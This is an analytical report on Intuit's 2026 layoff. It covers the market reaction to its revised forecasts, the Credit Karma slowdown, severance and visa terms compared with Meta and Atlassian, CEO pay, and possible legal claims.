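The shares rose strongly from early July, according to the German market report *Intuit-Aktie -12%* (2026), and stood at $357.46 when Intuit announced its full-year results on 25 August. Revenue and profit again beat expectations. But Intuit forecast revenue growth of 9% to 10% for fiscal 2027, down from 14%, and the shares fell about 9% after hours.

Intuit's shares were down 12% early the next day, Moadel (2026) reported in *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks*. Moadel wrote that investors were treating the forecast as the first real evidence that AI disruption was measurable. By the afternoon the shares were down only 3.2%, according to StockStory's *Intuit (INTU) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026), so buyers seem to have found the early price too low.

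Part of the disappointment came from a misleading comparison. SentiSense's *Analysts Slash Intuit Price Targets on Aug 26* (2026) compared Intuit's forecast of about $23 in adjusted earnings per share with analysts' estimate of about $27.31, and Khan's *JPMorgan Just Downgraded Intuit Stock* made a similar comparison. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026) pointed out that Intuit had started counting stock pay as a cost, so the two numbers measured different things. On the new basis, Intuit expected earnings per share to rise 23% to 24%. The midpoint of its revenue forecast was about 1.4% below analysts' average estimate, a real but small disappointment.

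The more serious news was that Intuit expected TurboTax revenue to grow by only 2% to 3%, compared with 7% the year before. (Moadel describes this as growth in the number of returns, but StockStory's comparison with 7% fits revenue.) Since Intuit also expected TurboTax Live revenue to grow by around 15%, revenue from the rest of TurboTax would have to shrink by another 9% to 14%. In May Goodarzi had described the customers he needed to win back as "a very small segment", so either the problem was larger than he thought or the solution was more expensive.

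Much of the slowdown was deliberate, since Intuit was cutting TurboTax prices to attract customers. Goodarzi told analysts he was "resetting expectations" because it was a good time to go on the offensive. Goldman had predicted that Intuit would probably cut prices to keep its customers, and its 2% forecast for TurboTax was very close to Intuit's own. The price cuts are strong evidence of competition, but they don't show whether Intuit feared losing customers to FreeTaxUSA or to a chatbot.

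According to Khan, Mark Murphy of JPMorgan lowered the rating to neutral because he thought AI now threatened QuickBooks as well, and because both QuickBooks and DIY tax were adding customers more slowly. JPMorgan cut its price target from $605 to $331. The concern about new customers is well founded, but QuickBooks Online accounting revenue had just grown 20%, which suggests that AI was not yet displacing the product. The price increases behind much of that revenue could equally explain the slower customer growth. Oppenheimer stayed positive and cut its target only slightly, from $406 to $380.

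Intuit repeated its forecast on 17 September (dpa-AFX, *Intuit Reiterates Q1, FY27 Outlook*, 2026). The shares still fell to $289.81 by 6 October, below their May low. Intuit's unchanged forecasts can't explain that fall.

### Credit Karma in November

On 19 November Intuit cut its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2027 to 8–9%. Credit Karma had been doing well, but 商傳媒's *財務軟體巨頭下修營收財測 股價重挫13%血流成河* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, attributes the whole reduction to a fall in its expected growth from 11–13% to 3–7%. Intuit's shares fell by as much as 13%.

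The new revenue forecast, $23.08 billion to $23.37 billion according to 24/7 Wall St., was close to the $23.06 billion Goldman had predicted in June. Goldman's prediction was close partly by luck, since its report was mostly about tax and the last reduction was unrelated to TurboTax.

AI is a more plausible cause of the trouble at Credit Karma than in DIY tax, because chatbots can also recommend loans and credit cards. Goodarzi said in November that AI tools and agents were becoming a new way for people to discover products, as search engines and app stores had. The investment newsletter Librarian Capital ran the headline "AI Comes for Credit Karma, But Don't Join the Panic" and said QuickBooks was fine.

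The economy could also be to blame. Paul Gu, chief executive of the lending marketplace Upstart, said economic conditions were putting pressure on the near-term outlook. But Upstart's lending had grown 44% in its latest quarter, to $4.1 billion, so demand for loans had not collapsed. This slightly favors the view that Credit Karma had a problem of its own, though Upstart is only one company and may have been taking business from others.

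Whatever the cause, it probably came too late to explain the layoff. Credit Karma's revenue grew 15% in the quarter before Intuit announced the cuts, and in September Intuit still stood by its forecast for the year.

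## What employees received and how they responded

Goodarzi wrote in his memo of 20 May that everyone losing their job would receive a calendar invitation titled "Discussion about leaving Intuit" by 9 a.m. Pacific time, which was noon for Mailchimp's staff in Atlanta and 9:30 p.m. for employees in India. A leader from their part of the company would then talk to them about their departure.

Some employees may have read about the layoff before they knew whether they were part of it. Reuters published its story about the memo in the morning, before noon in New York (9 a.m. Pacific), probably before the last invitations went out. Intuit posted the memo publicly at 1 p.m. Pacific, when the stock market closed.

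Companies announce layoffs alongside results to draw less attention to them, according to HRD America's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026), an article for human-resources managers. If that was Intuit's aim, it failed, since many headlines reported the job cuts together with the 20% fall in its share price. The timing may also have a simpler explanation, because Intuit's new profit forecast included the cost of the layoff and the company could hardly publish it without mentioning the cuts.

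### Pay, shares and health insurance

Departing employees in the United States stayed on the payroll until 31 July, a little over ten weeks after the announcement. They then received 16 weeks of base pay, plus two weeks for every year at Intuit.

Someone with six years' service would therefore get 28 weeks of severance. On a base salary of $150,000, that is about $81,000, plus roughly $30,000 for the weeks up to 31 July. Together, the payments equal the person's normal salary until about mid-February 2027.

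The ten-week transition covered the notice period that the WARN Act can require. The severance came on top.

But base pay is only part of what many technology workers earn. If the employee in this example also received $90,000 a year in shares and bonuses, 28 weeks of base pay would equal less than 18 weeks of total income.

Departing employees kept the shares due to vest in July. The memo didn't offer to speed up later vesting, so most people presumably lost their other unvested shares. Older staff who qualify for retirement are an exception, because Intuit's share awards generally give them a proportion of their unvested shares, according to the company's proxy statement (Intuit, 2025).

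The July shares were also worth much less than employees had expected. Intuit's stock closed at $785.13 on 31 July 2025 and at $307.07 on the day after the layoff announcement, a fall of 61%.

Departing staff had completed the fiscal year by 31 July and remained eligible for that year's bonus. Intuit didn't promise a particular amount in the memo.

Intuit also offered at least six months of "health insurance support" to people enrolled in its medical plans, but didn't say whether this covered the whole premium. If the six months began on 31 July, they would end slightly before the severance ran out for the employee with six years' service. Free mental health support lasted up to 60 days after the person left, and everyone could use a job placement service that helped with résumés, interviews and the job search.

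For employees on work visas, the ten more weeks of employment may have mattered more than the severance. Someone on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled technology workers, normally has up to 60 days after their employment ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Severance doesn't extend that period, but staying employed until 31 July delayed its start. An H-1B worker told of the layoff on 20 May therefore had about 19 weeks, until around the end of September. Intuit also paid for advice from outside immigration experts.

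Much less is known about the terms in other countries. Goodarzi promised a "country-specific package, based on local requirements", which could mean the legal minimum or something better. Most employees outside the United States probably worked in Canada, India or the United Kingdom. By Intuit's count in June 2023, only about 1.3% of its staff worked outside those three countries and the United States.

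### Comparison with Meta and Atlassian

Meta, the owner of Facebook, began notifying 8,000 people of layoffs on the same day as Intuit. The table compares Intuit's layoff terms for American employees with those HRD America lists for Meta and the software company Atlassian.

| | Intuit | Meta | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic severance | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | At least 16 weeks |
| Extra for each year of service | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
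| Total after six years | 28 weeks | 28 weeks | At least 22 weeks |
| Health insurance | At least 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |

HRD America cites an unnamed industry observer who thought Intuit's severance formula was more generous than many in technology that year, but it also calls 16 weeks plus an allowance for service the de facto standard for large American technology layoffs. The second description fits the table better. Intuit's severance was well above the legal minimum but about normal for a large American technology company, and Meta's health coverage lasted three times as long as Intuit's.

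### Almost no employee spoke publicly

Very little has been published about what Intuit's employees thought. Christopher quoted Goodarzi, Aujla and a company spokesperson, but no current or departing employee. *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure* (Estrada, 2026) quoted only the two executives, and HRD America's long, critical article included no employee either.

Other coverage described the mood in the industry. The Miami Herald's *TurboTax parent Intuit cuts thousands of jobs ahead of earnings* (2026) reported that employees were writing about the strain of layoffs on Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum for workers. The only person it quoted, a Reddit user, said that working for a company with random layoffs "has started to affect me a bit mentally". The article does not indicate that this person worked for Intuit.

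Allwork.Space's *Intuit to cut 17% of workforce in latest AI-linked tech restructuring* (2026) said Silicon Valley employees had become more concerned about AI, and gave a count of layoffs as its evidence. That count may explain why people would worry, but it doesn't measure how many did or what Intuit's staff believed.

Even a large collection of anonymous posts wouldn't reliably show how Intuit's employees felt about the layoff. People who are angry or frightened have more reason to post than people who are content, one person can post many times, and on most forums anyone can pretend to be an employee. If 200 of Intuit's roughly 18,000 workers posted and 180 of them were hostile, the hostile workers would be 90% of those posting but only 1% of the company. Posts can still be useful for facts that can be checked, such as which team a manager closed.

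Employees had good reason to stay silent even if they disapproved of the layoff. Departing staff were on Intuit's payroll until 31 July and were waiting for severance. Those who stayed had just seen the company dismiss about one in six of their colleagues.

### Whether employees had reason to believe the explanation

Employees learned less from the memo about whether AI was connected to the job cuts than analysts learned from Goodarzi a few hours later. The memo listed the "AI-native platform" first among the Big Bets and promised "done-for-you experiences" for customers. It neither blamed AI for the cuts nor denied a connection. An employee who had only the memo could reasonably have concluded that AI would do more of the work.

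HRD America called that inference "a reasonable reading of the available evidence" and said Intuit had a duty to confirm or refute it in detail. Its argument is partly mistaken. It describes a company announcing AI partnerships and layoffs in the same memo, but Goodarzi's memo mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and Intuit had signed agreements with both months earlier. The demand for detail was still fair. A spokesperson later told Christopher that "these decisions were not driven by AI replacing employees", which is a clear denial but doesn't explain who would do the work of the people leaving.

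In 2024, Goodarzi denied that Intuit laid people off to cut costs. In 2026, he was promising investors higher profits from the layoffs, which gave employees who remembered his denial another reason for doubt.

Intuit spoke more kindly of the employees it laid off in 2026 than of those it laid off in 2024. Goodarzi wrote in the 2026 memo that the decisions reflected "our changing structure, not the individuals in these roles". In 2024 the company had said that more than half of those leaving were not meeting expectations, which probably hurt them in job interviews.

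The cuts' effect on the workload of those who stayed depends on whether the eliminated work was really unnecessary. If a team loses 17% of its people and keeps all its work, each remaining person has to do about 20% more. Aujla told Estrada that he wanted more "principal-to-principal discussions", in which the people responsible for a decision talk to each other directly. Without coordinators, engineers and the remaining managers would have to arrange those discussions themselves.

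HRD America warned of "survivor syndrome", the guilt, anxiety and lower productivity that employees who keep their jobs can experience after a mass layoff. This is a plausible risk at Intuit, particularly after two large layoffs in under two years. But the article offered no evidence about Intuit's staff, and no public survey compares their morale before and after May. Resignations are also hard to trace because Intuit's annual headcount doesn't separate them from dismissals.

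### Goodarzi's pay

No named employee seems to have publicly objected to Goodarzi's pay, though it is an obvious potential grievance. He received $36.8 million for fiscal 2025, including $32.9 million in shares and options. That was 152 times the median employee's pay of $242,190. HRD America asked whether he or the board would take a pay cut alongside the layoff, but Intuit didn't respond.

Cutting the CEO's pay would have saved few jobs. His entire pay for the year equals that of about 152 median employees, roughly 5% of the number Intuit dismissed. The complaint is stronger as an argument about fairness, because the people who decided on the layoff didn't visibly share the hardship it caused.

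Executives lost money as the share price fell. On 31 July 2025 Goodarzi held unvested share awards worth about $103 million. At the closing price on 21 May 2026, the same awards would have been worth about $40 million. But ordinary employees' unvested shares lost the same percentage of their value, and those dismissed also lost their salaries.

His severance terms are much better than the laid-off employees'. If Intuit dismissed him without cause, he would receive a year's salary and target bonus, which came to $3.9 million in the proxy statement's example. He would also receive shares worth about $41 million at the July 2025 price. An ordinary employee would need 18 years at Intuit to get a year's base pay under the memo's formula.

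Intuit gave Goodarzi new equity awards on 23 July 2026, eight days before most of the departing American staff left. Arkolith's *Goodarzi Sasan K* (2026), a summary of the regulatory filing, lists three awards of about 69,000, 31,000 and 52,000 units but gives no dollar value. Most of his pay is equity, so the grants were probably part of his regular pay, but the timing would still have looked bad to employees who were about to leave.

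### Legal claims and new jobs

By November 2026 there was no prominent report of a lawsuit by laid-off Intuit employees. Law360's *Intuit Hid True Status Of TurboTax Business, Investor Alleges* describes a proposed class action, filed by an investor in July, accusing the company of hiding TurboTax's weakness and Goodarzi of fraudulently enriching himself by more than $36 million. These claims are unproven and concern what Intuit told shareholders, not directly how it treated its staff.

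*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that Meta employees sued over their layoffs, alleging that the company chose whom to dismiss partly by using AI systems, keystroke records and figures on each person's AI use. Someone on parental or medical leave types nothing and uses no AI, so these measures could make them look unproductive. Meta said the claims had no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

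AI software could help a company choose whom to dismiss even if it did none of their work. There is no public evidence that Intuit selected people this way. Goodarzi's statement that the cuts reflected structure doesn't quite settle the question, because a company that keeps some of its product managers still has to choose which ones.

The lack of a similar case against Intuit is only weak evidence that employees thought the process was fair. Employers often require people to give up legal claims in return for severance. Goodarzi's contract has such a condition, but Intuit hasn't published the agreement it offered staff. If it asked employees aged 40 or over to waive age-discrimination claims, federal law would have required it to give them a list of the job titles and ages of the people it selected. Some former employees may therefore have better evidence about the layoff than Intuit has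 published.

Intuit closed its whole Reno office. There is no good public record of how employees there responded or how many found work nearby. The support listed in the memo didn't include help moving to one of the company's remaining offices.

No one has published a count of where Intuit's former employees went. They were looking for work in a year when technology companies had already laid off more than 114,000 people by 22 May, according to figures Christopher cited from the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, compared with about 124,600 in all of 2025. Project managers and business operations staff may have had particular trouble finding work if other companies were also removing layers of management.

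Some of the laid-off employees may eventually return to Intuit or to similar jobs elsewhere. Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had carried out layoffs in the previous year. According to the March 2026 survey, cited by HRD America, about 36% of organizations that had made "AI-led" layoffs had already rehired for more than half of the jobs. Intuit denies that its layoff was AI-led, so the figure is a poor guide to its plans.
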